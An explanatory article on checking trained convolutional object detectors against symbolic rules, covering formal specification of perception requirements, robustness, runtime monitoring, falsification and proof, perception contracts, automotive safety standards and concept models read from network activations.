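# Checking whether a trained convolutional network obeys symbolic rules

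## What is checked, and what "verify" can mean

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes images by sliding small learned filters over them, layer after layer. Engineers use CNNs to find pedestrians in camera pictures, read traffic signs and screen medical scans. They usually judge a network by its accuracy on test images it was not trained on. A network can score well on this test and still contradict facts that people take for granted. For example, it may detect an arm and two legs in a picture but no person. Checking a network against symbolic rules means writing such facts as logical formulas, then testing whether the trained network's predictions, and sometimes the numbers inside it, satisfy them.

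Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, checked two off-the-shelf object detectors against the rule "Heads and limbs belong to a person". The detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, were trained on MS COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. The rule matters for safety because a pedestrian behind a parked van may show the camera only a head and one arm. A detector that picks up the arm without reporting a person has missed someone who may be about to step into the road.

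### The parts of the network

A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer as a function g(A·x + b). The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b, and applies a simple function g such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. In the simplest kind, every output of a layer depends on every input. A CNN drops most of these connections and makes many of the remaining ones share weights, which amounts to moving one small filter across the image.

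Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the image matches the pattern the filter detects. A layer with 256 filters outputs 256 maps. The maps are often coarser than the image, so one cell in a late layer can correspond to a patch many pixels wide.

Splitting the network after any layer gives an encoder e, which turns pixels into an internal representation, and a head h, which turns that representation into a prediction. The whole network is then f(x) = h(e(x)). A rule can concern e(x) as well as f(x), so the choice of layer matters.

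After training, the weights are fixed and f is an ordinary mathematical function. Although no programmer wrote it, it follows a precise sequence of instructions, which Bollig considers enough to make it a candidate for formal verification.

### Writing the rule as a formula

Schwalbe and colleagues turned their sentence about heads and limbs into a formula over pixel positions p and q in one image:

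IsBodyPart(p) → ∃q (IsPerson(q) ∧ CloseBy(p, q))

IsBodyPart, IsPerson and CloseBy are predicates, which here take pixel positions and return true or false. IsBodyPart(p) is shorthand for "p shows an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle". The experiments use these five parts, so the "head" in the English sentence is represented only by an eye. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃q means "there is a q such that". CloseBy allows some slack at the edges because coarse activation maps can make an arm appear to extend a few pixels beyond the person it belongs to.

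The arrow means implication. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A pixel of sky therefore satisfies the formula, because it shows no body part. A network that never detects body parts also satisfies the rule, at every pixel of every image. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is a risk with any rule of this form.

As written, the formula is about a single pixel. Adding ∀p ("for every p") in front makes it a claim about a whole image, and adding "for every image" in front of that makes it a claim about the network. ∀ and ∃ are the two quantifiers of predicate logic.

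The truth values come from the network rather than the actual scene. IsPerson is true where the detector has drawn a person box, and IsArm is true where its activations indicate an arm. The rule therefore tests whether the detector's person boxes are consistent with its activations for arms. If the detector misses both the arm and the person, the rule holds even though the pedestrian is missing from the output. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that a breach of the rule need not be a detection error.

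### The general question

Nearly every check on a trained network is an attempt to answer one question:

for every x in B, does P(x, f(x)) hold?

B is the input scope, the set of inputs for which someone claims the property holds. P is the property, which may mention the input, the output or both. For the rule about limbs, f needs extra outputs that supply IsArm and the other predicates. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the version that most verification programs accept, in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output. The input condition corresponds to B.

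Equivalently, we can ask whether P(x, f(x)) is false for some x in B. One such counterexample refutes the claim, whereas confirming examples prove it only if they include every x in B.

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. Take an image x₀ to which the network assigns some class, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

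The bars measure distance between images. A common measure is the largest change to any single number in the grid, though Bollig adds up all the changes instead. Cordeiro and colleagues use a slightly different condition, that the output scores should move by at most some small δ. A network can meet one condition and fail the other, because a tiny shift in the scores can change the answer when two classes are nearly tied, while a much larger shift can leave it unchanged when one class is well ahead.

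Even this modest scope includes too many images to test one by one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are about 3 to the power 150,528 variants, a number with roughly 72,000 digits. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property also covers images that are not in any data set.

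Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to write down. It needs only one image, a distance and the network's own classes, with no definition of what makes something, say, a stop sign. But it has little to do with correctness, since a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore class robustness as a geometric property, separate from domain-specific properties, which depend on what the data mean. The rule about heads and limbs is domain-specific.

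### Four activities under one name

Engineers use "verification" for methods that vary widely in strength. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 workshop report, applies the word to both formal and non-formal techniques. It leaves open whether their results deserve different levels of confidence, and whether two techniques applied to the same system check the same property. For rules about CNNs, at least four activities are called verification, and they differ mainly in how they treat the scope B.

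**Scoring a test set.** Here B is a finite collection of images. Schwalbe and colleagues evaluate their formula on each image and average the results into a consistency score for the network. The score can be used to compare networks, and the lowest-scoring images are useful for a person to review. Once the predicates exist, the check needs no further labels, because both sides of the implication come from the network. A high score shows that the rule mostly held on those images. Whether it will hold elsewhere depends on how well the images represent the conditions of use, as Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge. If the images are a fair sample, one can use statistics to bound the probability of a breach. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting backed by the US National Science Foundation, cautions that such bounds can miss rare events and depend on assumptions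 about the inputs that may fail in practice.

A monitor checks the rule while the system is in use, on each image as the camera delivers it, so B shrinks to one input at a time. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the monitor periodically evaluates the running system and raises an alert when the behaviour is undesirable. For the pedestrian detector, the alarm goes off when the formula's truth value at some pixel falls too low. Because the alarm has a location, the vehicle's software can discard only the suspicious part of the prediction, or ignore a warning far from the vehicle's path. Monitoring gives no guarantee in advance. If no alarm goes off, the rule held on that image, but the network may still have missed a pedestrian. An alarm may also be false.

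**Falsification** is a search through B for a counterexample. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, treat adversarial attacks, which look for tiny changes to an image that change a classifier's prediction, as attempts to falsify local robustness. They extend the idea to rules such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". In robotics and aviation, the search often runs in a simulator. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding disturbances in the environment that cause a system to fail. A successful search yields a specific input that anyone can confirm as a counterexample by running the network once. An unsuccessful search does not establish whether there is no counterexample or the search was too weak to find one.

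**Proof.** A verifier is a program that tries to determine, by mathematical reasoning about the weights, whether a property holds for all of B. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists three possible results from Marabou, a widely used verifier: a guarantee that the property holds, a concrete counterexample, or an inconclusive answer, for instance because time ran out. The guarantee is the only result from the four activities that covers inputs nobody has tried.

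A guarantee covers only B, so a proof of robustness around one photograph of a pedestrian does not extend to another photograph. It also applies to a mathematical model of the network, which can differ from the program that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most verifiers model the network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. Researchers have found inputs on which the running program violates a property that the verifier had proved. A verifier's counterexample may also no longer violate the property when someone runs it on the real implementation.

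The experiments in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* consist of scoring and monitoring, though the title could lead a reader to expect proofs. Calling these activities "verification" is legitimate, but a reader learns little from a claim that a network was "verified" against a rule without knowing whether that meant proof, scoring or monitoring, and over what scope.

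### Two meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" is similarly ambiguous. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function too complicated for anyone, including its developers, to understand from a proprietary function, which may be simple but is hidden from outsiders.

Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1 are black boxes only in the sense that they are hard to understand. Anyone can download their weights and record every activation, but none of those numbers is labeled "arm". COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its workings are secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a 2026 paper that takes up Rudin's distinction between these two kinds of black box, notes that COMPAS's documentation suggests the program is not especially complex.

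Authors switch between these meanings of "black box", sometimes within a few pages. Dankworth and colleagues attribute the narrowness of earlier attacks to the "black-box nature" of neural networks, meaning that the networks are hard to understand. They then use "black-box" for attacks that need access only to a network's inputs and outputs. Their own attack is white-box because it uses the network's internals, but the network is still a black box in Rudin's sense of being too complicated to comprehend.

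For checking rules, access is the more practical constraint. Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and see outputs, but not weights or activations. Falsification is still possible with this access, though less efficient. Verifiers that analyze the weights require more access, as do methods that identify a concept such as "arm" from the activation maps.

### Three gaps between a rule and a standard CNN

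Full access still leaves the rule about heads and limbs without anything to attach to. Schwalbe and colleagues identify three reasons.

The inputs are pixels, so no input variable represents "arm", and there is no practical way to state in pixel values when an arm is present. Requirements are easier to state for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a network that takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds. It must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, a requirement an engineer can write as ranges on the five inputs and a condition on the output.

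A network's outputs cover few classes because labelling images costs money and developers label only what the task requires. A standard object detector has an output for "person" but none for wrists or ankles, so only the right-hand side of the implication can be evaluated. Developers cannot always add the missing outputs during training, because they may not yet know which concepts later rules will need, as Dankworth and colleagues observe.

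The intermediate values have no agreed meaning. A network trained to find people may well encode something about arms, but no specification fixes which activations carry that information, and a second network trained on the same images may arrange it differently. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same obstacle in robotics as a fundamental mismatch between the learned representations that perception systems use and the variables in which engineers write specifications. Engineers can bridge this gap by adding a classifier for each missing concept, such as a gripper "holding" an object, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that each classifier can introduce its own errors.

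Local robustness can be checked without closing any of these gaps, which partly explains why so much verification research has concentrated on it. The rule about heads and limbs needs at least a working IsArm. Schwalbe and colleagues supplied one with a concept model, a small classifier attached to the network's activations that predicts whether a concept is present. The check therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier mistakes a branch for an arm, the rule fails at a pixel where the detector made no error.

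## Why requirements for perception are hard to write formally

Nobody has defined "arm" in terms of pixel values, so engineers cannot prove that an arm classifier is correct, though they can measure how often it errs on labelled images. Ordinary software seldom has this problem. For example, a sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, and a programmer can write that requirement in a line or two of logic. Bollig similarly says that requirements such as termination come naturally for programs, while it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network.

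### The stop-sign argument

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that controls a car from camera pictures. The car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in the front view:

for every image x, StopSign(x) → f(x) = "decelerate"

The right-hand side is easy to write formally because "decelerate" is one of the network's outputs. The difficulty is in defining StopSign(x), and the argument that nobody can write it has five steps.

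1. A verifier works on the numbers in the image, so StopSign has to be a formula over pixel values.
2. The formula has to be true of every image that shows a stop sign, whatever the sign's position, angle and colour, and false of every other image.
3. Anyone could then substitute the pixel values of a new image into the formula and read off whether it shows a stop sign. The formula would be a stop-sign detector, and a perfect one.
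4. With that detector in hand, as Xie and colleagues put it, "machine learning would not be necessary in the first place".
5. Engineers train networks for this job because they have not managed to write the detector by hand. So they do not have the formula either.

Xie and colleagues credit the claim that such a formula may be impossible to a 2016 paper by Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh. In that paper, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) make the point more briefly and with a different example, asking what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They call writing specifications for learned components "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". A machine passes the Turing test if a human judge cannot tell it from a person, so they presumably mean tasks in which human judgement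 is the only standard of correctness.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace the worry that requirements for perception are hard to write formally back to a 2012 paper on driver assistance by Spanfelner and colleagues. They add evidence from psychology that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples.

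The argument is persuasive, but it is inferred from past failure and has not been proved. In one sense the formula already exists, because a trained stop-sign network is itself a formula over pixel values. Some verifiers begin by translating a network into such a formula. But engineers have no reason, independent of the training, to believe that this formula means "stop sign". Xie and colleagues accept this limitation and use a second trained network, called a specification network, to represent StopSign.

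Step 3 also has a gap, because a definition need not give a usable procedure. With an exact model of the camera, we could define an image as showing a stop sign if some arrangement of objects that includes a stop sign would produce it. Checking one image against this definition would mean searching through all possible arrangements, which is impractical for a detector. The gap matters little for current verifiers, which typically accept only formulas without quantifiers such as "there is some arrangement". For those formulas, substituting the pixel values is mechanical.

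The main limit of the argument is in step 2, which requires a formula that is correct for every image. Many useful requirements are much weaker.

### Partial requirements

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish complete from partial specifications. A complete specification admits exactly one output for each permitted input. A partial one rules out some outputs and leaves the rest open, but it still applies to a potentially infinite set of images, which no training set does. For a classifier that answers yes or no, a partial specification can take two forms:

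sufficient condition: C(x) → f(x) = yes

necessary condition: f(x) = yes → C(x)

One proposed sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all correctly connected. This condition is not necessary, since a pedestrian may use a wheelchair or have their head hidden behind something. A proposed necessary condition is a height below 8 feet (about 2.4 metres), which is clearly not sufficient.

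Neither condition is exact. Salay and Czarnecki qualify both with the phrase "with high likelihood", and a shop-window mannequin meets the sufficient condition without being a person. A verifier would treat either condition as true without exception, so a violation does not prove that the network is wrong. The rule about heads and limbs is a partial requirement of the same kind. It treats a visible limb as sufficient for a person to be nearby, but does not constrain images without visible limbs.

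Some partial knowledge describes outputs only in aggregate, so engineers cannot use it to show that any single output is wrong. For example, if they know how pedestrians' heights are distributed, one unusually tall detection breaks no rule, but a thousand detections with the wrong spread of heights suggest a fault.

Developers can also replace a requirement they cannot specify with a stronger one that they can. Salay and Czarnecki's example is "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that detects all obstacles within 10 metres meets this requirement. Engineers can program obstacle detection by hand using radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detecting obstacles is enough for avoiding collisions, but not when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is the pedestrian.

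### Tying words to pixels

Written in logic, the sufficient condition for a pedestrian says that the image contains distinct objects l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, a, a′, t, h)

The formula is precise, but it defines one word using four others, and nobody can define any of the five in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after an older debate in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. The logic is adequate, but its predicates have no agreed connection to the image. Even "less than 8 feet tall" has this problem, because height in a picture is measured in pixels, and converting that to feet requires the distance to the object.

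Adding an "arm" output to the network does not solve the problem, because that output is also a learned guess with no definition to check it against. The same is true of a concept model.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language closer to images than logic is, such as deformable part models, which represent a body as a jointed arrangement of parts that software can match against pixels. Such a model still learns partly from examples, but they accept it as a specification because a person can inspect it and understand roughly which shapes it covers.

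Rules over learned concepts are useful even without formal definitions of those concepts. Consider the rule that if an arm is visible, a person is nearby. If the rule is true of the real scene, and the arm classifier detects an arm but the person detector detects no person nearby, then the classifier, the detector or both are wrong.

### Which images count

Every claim of the form "for every x in B" also needs a definition of B. The simplest choice is all pixel arrays, but nearly all of these look like television static. Suppose a network has outputs for both "stop sign" and "red", and an engineer tries to prove that it never reports a stop sign without reporting red. The proof will probably fail because some pattern of static breaks the rule, and the engineer will learn almost nothing from that pattern about how the network behaves on images of real streets.

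Xie and colleagues complain that counterexamples to global properties often lie outside the data the network was built for and are of little value. Seshia and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2016 for models of a vehicle's surroundings. Verification engineers traditionally use a model that includes more behaviour than can occur, which is safe but pessimistic. Seshia and colleagues expect that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, this approach would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

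An engineer wants the requirement to cover all realistic street images, but a formula for that set would itself be a detector of realistic street images, so the stop-sign argument applies to it too. Wing (2020) describes a statistical version of this difficulty in *Trustworthy AI*. She suggests that a property should hold for the data distributions that real-world phenomena produce, not for arbitrary ones. Someone then has to specify the unseen data, and will tend to rely on the same assumptions that went into building the model. Wing calls this a seeming deadlock and proposes that engineers either test the data specification separately with statistical tools, or start with a specification small enough to inspect by hand and refine it as verification reveals faults.

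Local robustness avoids the problem because it covers only images close to one real photograph, but this leaves out almost all the pictures the camera will take.

### What an engineer can write for a camera

Robustness is one of many properties people want from neural networks. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, sorts these properties into ten categories. Two of these, coverage goals for test suites and properties of training algorithms, do not directly constrain what a trained detector outputs. The table applies the other eight to a detector that receives camera images.

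| Property | What it requires | Can an engineer write it for a camera-based detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Nearby inputs get the same answer | Yes, using only pixel distances and outputs |
| Input-output relation | If x meets P, then x and f(x) meet Q | Only if P is a condition on pixel values, which "shows a stop sign" is not |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same meaning for the task get the same answer | Yes for exact operations such as a one-pixel shift; no for "the same street in snow" |
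| Monotonicity | A higher-ranked input gets an output ranked at least as high | Rarely, since images have no natural ranking |
| Fairness | A sensitive attribute does not influence the answer | Not as a condition on pixels; yes as a comparison of error rates on labelled images |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from a stated probability distribution | Only indirectly, through a program that generates scenes |
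| Temporal property | Outputs over time follow a stated pattern | Partly, as a rule about detections in successive frames |
| System-level property | The whole vehicle behaves safely | Yes, without mentioning pixels |

A formally stated requirement can still be unreasonable. Global robustness, for example, requires any two images closer than some distance β to get similar answers. If "similar" means the same class and the rule covers all pixel arrays, no useful classifier can satisfy it. A picture of a stop sign can be changed into a picture of the sky in steps smaller than β. A useful classifier puts those two pictures in different classes, so its answer must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step break the rule.

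Invariance is hard to state exactly. If g shifts an image one pixel to the right, a classifier f should satisfy f(g(x)) = f(x). For a detector that draws boxes, the box should move too, so the requirement becomes f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ shifts the box. Salay and Czarnecki call this an equivariant. But the shift pushes one column of pixels out of the image, which may remove a pedestrian at the edge. An exact requirement would have to exclude such cases, and recognising them is itself a perception task.

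Monotonicity and fairness are easier to state for a network that approves loans than for one that detects pedestrians, because the loan network's inputs are named attributes such as income and sex. A bank can require that a higher income never hurts an applicant, all else being equal, or that changing only the applicant's sex doesn't change the decision. The pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, and no pixel records a person's sex or skin colour. Two street photographs that differ only in one of those attributes would have to come from image editing or a simulator.

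Temporal rules are promising for cameras on vehicles. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) count object permanence and physical plausibility among the most important requirements for autonomous systems. For example, a pedestrian detected in one frame should not vanish from the next unless something, such as a van, has blocked the view. But checking for that exception again depends on perception. Existing tools are also poorly suited to these rules, which involve both time and high-dimensional images. Verifiers for control software handle time well but typically work with low-dimensional models, such as 10 to 15 differential equations for a car, while verifiers for CNNs handle many dimensions but ignore time.

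Unlike the other properties, global robustness, invariance and monotonicity compare two runs of the network, so a monitor that sees one image and one output cannot detect a violation. It would have to construct a second image and run the network again. The difference is smaller for proofs. In the survey, Seshia and colleagues judge that properties of pairs of runs are in theory not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties.

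They also propose a version of robustness that deals with meaning. Let s be a description of a scene, listing the cars, pedestrians and road, and let R(s) be the image that a rendering procedure makes from it. Then

for all s and s′, if s ≈ s′ then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Here two inputs are "close" if they show similar streets, even if their pixels differ. An engineer can state requirements about pedestrians directly, because s lists them. However, every conclusion depends on how closely R resembles the real camera.

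Apart from system-level properties, most requirements that an engineer can write exactly for a network that processes camera images specify only that two of its outputs should agree, not what the correct output is.

The standard property language, VNN-LIB, reflects the field's focus on local robustness. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, VNN-LIB was designed with that property in mind, and its older form allowed only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a more rigorous foundation. A better language can express more properties, but a requirement about stop signs would still need a definition of a stop sign, which is missing.

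### Moving the requirement to the whole vehicle

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's own answer in 2016 was to stop specifying the perception component exactly and specify the vehicle instead. An automatic emergency brake has to keep a minimum distance Δ from obstacles while the car is moving. The 2018 survey writes this in signal temporal logic, a language for properties of quantities that vary over time:

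G [moving → dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

G means "at all times". The formula doesn't mention pixels, and we can use it to rank perception errors by their consequences. Missing a pedestrian ahead of the car can break the rule, while missing one on a distant pavement may change nothing. A parked car satisfies the formula vacuously, which illustrates Fulton and colleagues' point that safety constraints are necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

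Proving such a formula is another matter, because the proof has to pass through the camera. Fulton and colleagues give a textbook model of a car at position x that approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v and maximum braking b. The car can still stop in time as long as

v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. The control program may accelerate only if enough room to stop will remain at its next decision, and engineers can use a theorem prover to prove that the car never passes the sign. But the proof assumes that the sign's location, m, is known. A real car has to find the sign in the camera image, and if the network misses it, the car drives through the junction even though the theorem is still true.

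Engineers normally handle such dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that the controller is safe if perception meets some condition, then prove separately that perception meets it. For a learned component, that condition is the specification nobody could write. Seshia and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could derive constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level requirement. They said these constraints were useful for deciding where to look for counterexamples but did not amount to a specification.

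Perception contracts are a more recent attempt to fill the gap. A contract is a function M that takes the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings and returns a set of estimates that the network might give in that state. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes the trade-off in choosing M. An M that returns only the network's actual estimate is exact but as opaque as the network, while one that returns every possible estimate is simple but useless for proving safety. The method starts with a controller that is provably safe with perfect measurements and uses that proof to work out how much perception error the controller can tolerate.

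If a car is really 0.5 metres left of the lane's centre, the contract might allow any estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 metres. An engineer then proves that the car stays in its lane whichever estimate in that range the controller receives, and does the same for every other position. None of this requires defining a lane marking in pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires that M cover the network's real outputs in at least part of the relevant range of environments, and that the vehicle remain within its safe states when M replaces the network. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and, as in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for landing aircraft by camera.

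This is the most convincing reply to the stop-sign argument because it requires only what safety needs from perception. Its weak point is the first condition on M. The safety proof covers a vehicle that uses M in place of the network. The claim that the real network stays inside M is based on data, and it may fail in weather or on roads that the data did not include. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by putting confidence intervals on the perception errors, verifying the vehicle under those intervals, and then measuring how valid the assumptions are.

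Another approach keeps the network but replaces the camera with a learned image generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this approach to settle every case in an emergency-braking benchmark, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left unresolved. However, there is no formal guarantee that the generator behaves like a real camera.

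Moving the requirement to the surrounding system also works only if that system has a measurable goal. When a network marks tumours on scans for a doctor, there is no equivalent of the minimum distance, and the stop-sign argument applies again to the requirement "mark every tumour".

### Safety standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Its Part 6, on software, assumes that engineers specify each component's safety requirements completely and check every refinement against the level above. Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 of the 2011 edition requirement by requirement. Its tables of methods list formal notations and formal verification as options alongside natural language, inspection and others, and how strongly each is recommended depends on the level of risk.

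They also estimated how much of the standard still applies when its assumption fails, weighting the methods by strength of recommendation. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to a component that people can interpret but cannot specify. If the component has a specification but people cannot interpret it, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A CNN for perception typically has neither a specification nor interpretability.

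Their proposed amendment would require developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and to set explicit requirements for the data set. They also conclude from the stop-sign argument that developers who can specify a safety requirement completely, and can acceptably program it by hand, should do so instead of training a network.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study, explains that these include inadequate specifications and performance limits, if they can lead to dangerous behaviour under some conditions. An incomplete requirement for "pedestrian" is therefore a recognised source of risk. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

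ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the two older standards to cover learned components. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements on the process or the product are not possible, given the range of applications and the pace of change. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The contents list includes headings on refining the definition of the input space, choosing metrics and thresholds, and virtual and physical testing, but no heading mentions formal specification or formal verification.

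*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. It finds that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand back control on request. Perception contracts are meant to supply this missing link between vehicle and component.

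ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026, and a third edition of ISO 26262 is in draft. In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions reported a plan to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and expected the new edition in 2027 at the earliest. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028.

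Developers can already use partial formal rules as evidence under the existing documents. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) turns such rules into monitors that check an AI component in use and can trigger a switch to a safe state. The paper classifies these monitors as safety mechanisms under ISO 26262 and as a contribution to operational monitoring under ISO/PAS 8800.

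## Reading concepts out of a trained network

Schwalbe and colleagues trained the concept models for "arm" and the other body parts without changing the detectors' weights, so the check applies to the network that will be deployed.

### Training a concept model

The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that later steps cannot change its predictions.
2. Choose a layer, run labelled images through the network up to that layer, and store the activations.
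3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the stored activations.
4. Attach the classifier to the layer. Each new image then yields a concept prediction along with the network's usual output.

For a concept that applies to a whole image, such as "snowy street", the classifier is normally linear:

c(x) = σ(w · e(x) + b)

Here e(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. The product w · e(x) multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

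For "arm", the location matters too. The classifier therefore takes as input the activations at a single cell, one number per filter, and applies the same w and b at every cell. This is a 1×1 convolution, and its output is a coarse mask that Schwalbe and colleagues enlarge to the size of the image by interpolation. At a layer with 256 filters, the concept model has only 257 learned numbers.

To turn c(x) into a yes or no, we pick a threshold θ and count the concept as present when c(x) > θ. Because σ always increases, this happens exactly when

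w · z + b > ln(θ / (1 − θ))

where z = e(x). At θ = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero. The points where the two sides are equal form a flat boundary, which cuts the representation space into two half-spaces, one for "arm" and one for "no arm". Suppose there are only two filters, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The boundary is then the line 2z₁ − z₂ = 1. The point (1.5, 1) lies on the "arm" side with a score of 0.73, and the point (0.5, 1) lies on the other side with 0.27. Changing θ slides the line without turning it.

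A flat boundary is a linear condition, which verifiers can handle. But the boundary is flat only in the representation space. Because the encoder is nonlinear, the set of images it maps to the "arm" side can have a very complicated shape.

Dankworth and colleagues regard linear models as a good compromise between single neurons and more complex classifiers. A large classifier might match the labels better, but it could do so by learning to recognise arms itself, and then we would learn less about the network from its output.

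### From single filters to weighted combinations

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) traces the idea to three methods. Network Dissection (2017) compared each filter's activation map with labelled masks to find the concept that matched it best. Net2Vec (2018) instead learned a weighted combination of all the filters, and its vectors roughly obeyed sums such as "tree ≈ wood + green". TCAV (2018) worked with whole images, and its term for w is "concept activation vector". It also measured how sensitive an output class's score is to the concept (*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, 2021).

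Single filters are a poor place to look for concepts. When Mikriukov and colleagues compared the methods on the same networks, Network Dissection, which matches concepts to single filters, produced the worst masks. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give the usual explanation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*: networks represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. They caution that finding a concept in a layer does not show how the network uses it.

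*ConEx* (2026) computes w without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of images without the concept from the average of images with it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses evidence that a classifier's weights can point away from the concept's real direction when the activations are noisy. Suppose one filter carries the concept plus some noise, and a second filter carries only the same noise. A good classifier gives the second filter a negative weight to cancel the noise, although that filter contains nothing about the concept. This is a problem when adding "arm" to an activation by moving it along w, but it matters less when checking a rule, which only requires correct answers about where arms are.

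### Concepts that do not fit one half-space

If a half-space represents the concept "car", any weighted average of two activations on the "car" side of the boundary is also on that side. Recent work suggests that networks often don't represent all cars in similar ways, so a half-space may be a poor model of the concept.

Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate weight vector for each image, called a local concept embedding, that separates a concept from its background in that image alone. They computed 3,212 of these embeddings from MS COCO photographs, covering 19 classes (people, vehicles and animals), and clustered them. In two object detectors, the embeddings for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In four image classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters, perhaps because the classifiers' training pictures mostly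 show one large object.

Different concepts also overlapped. More than 20% of the embeddings had a nearest neighbour from another category, and cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network tested. The authors found two causes in the data: some vehicles carried two conflicting labels, and "truck" covered everything from pickups to articulated lorries.

These results probably overstate how varied the concepts themselves are, because a local embedding depends on the background as well as the object. People who are surfing, for example, can form their own cluster partly because of the water. The variation is still a problem for a rule about cars, since a single concept model may fit the common near cars and miss the distant ones. An "if car" rule would then be vacuously satisfied for every distant car. The smaller groups reportedly disappear into the average with as few as 50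 to 100 training images.

One remedy is to train a model for each group and define "car" as "near car or middle-distance car or distant car". The region is then a union of half-spaces, which is still easy to write in logic. But the gain may be modest. When Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the local embeddings within each cluster and used the best-matching average for each image, the masks were about as good as Net2Vec's, or slightly better.

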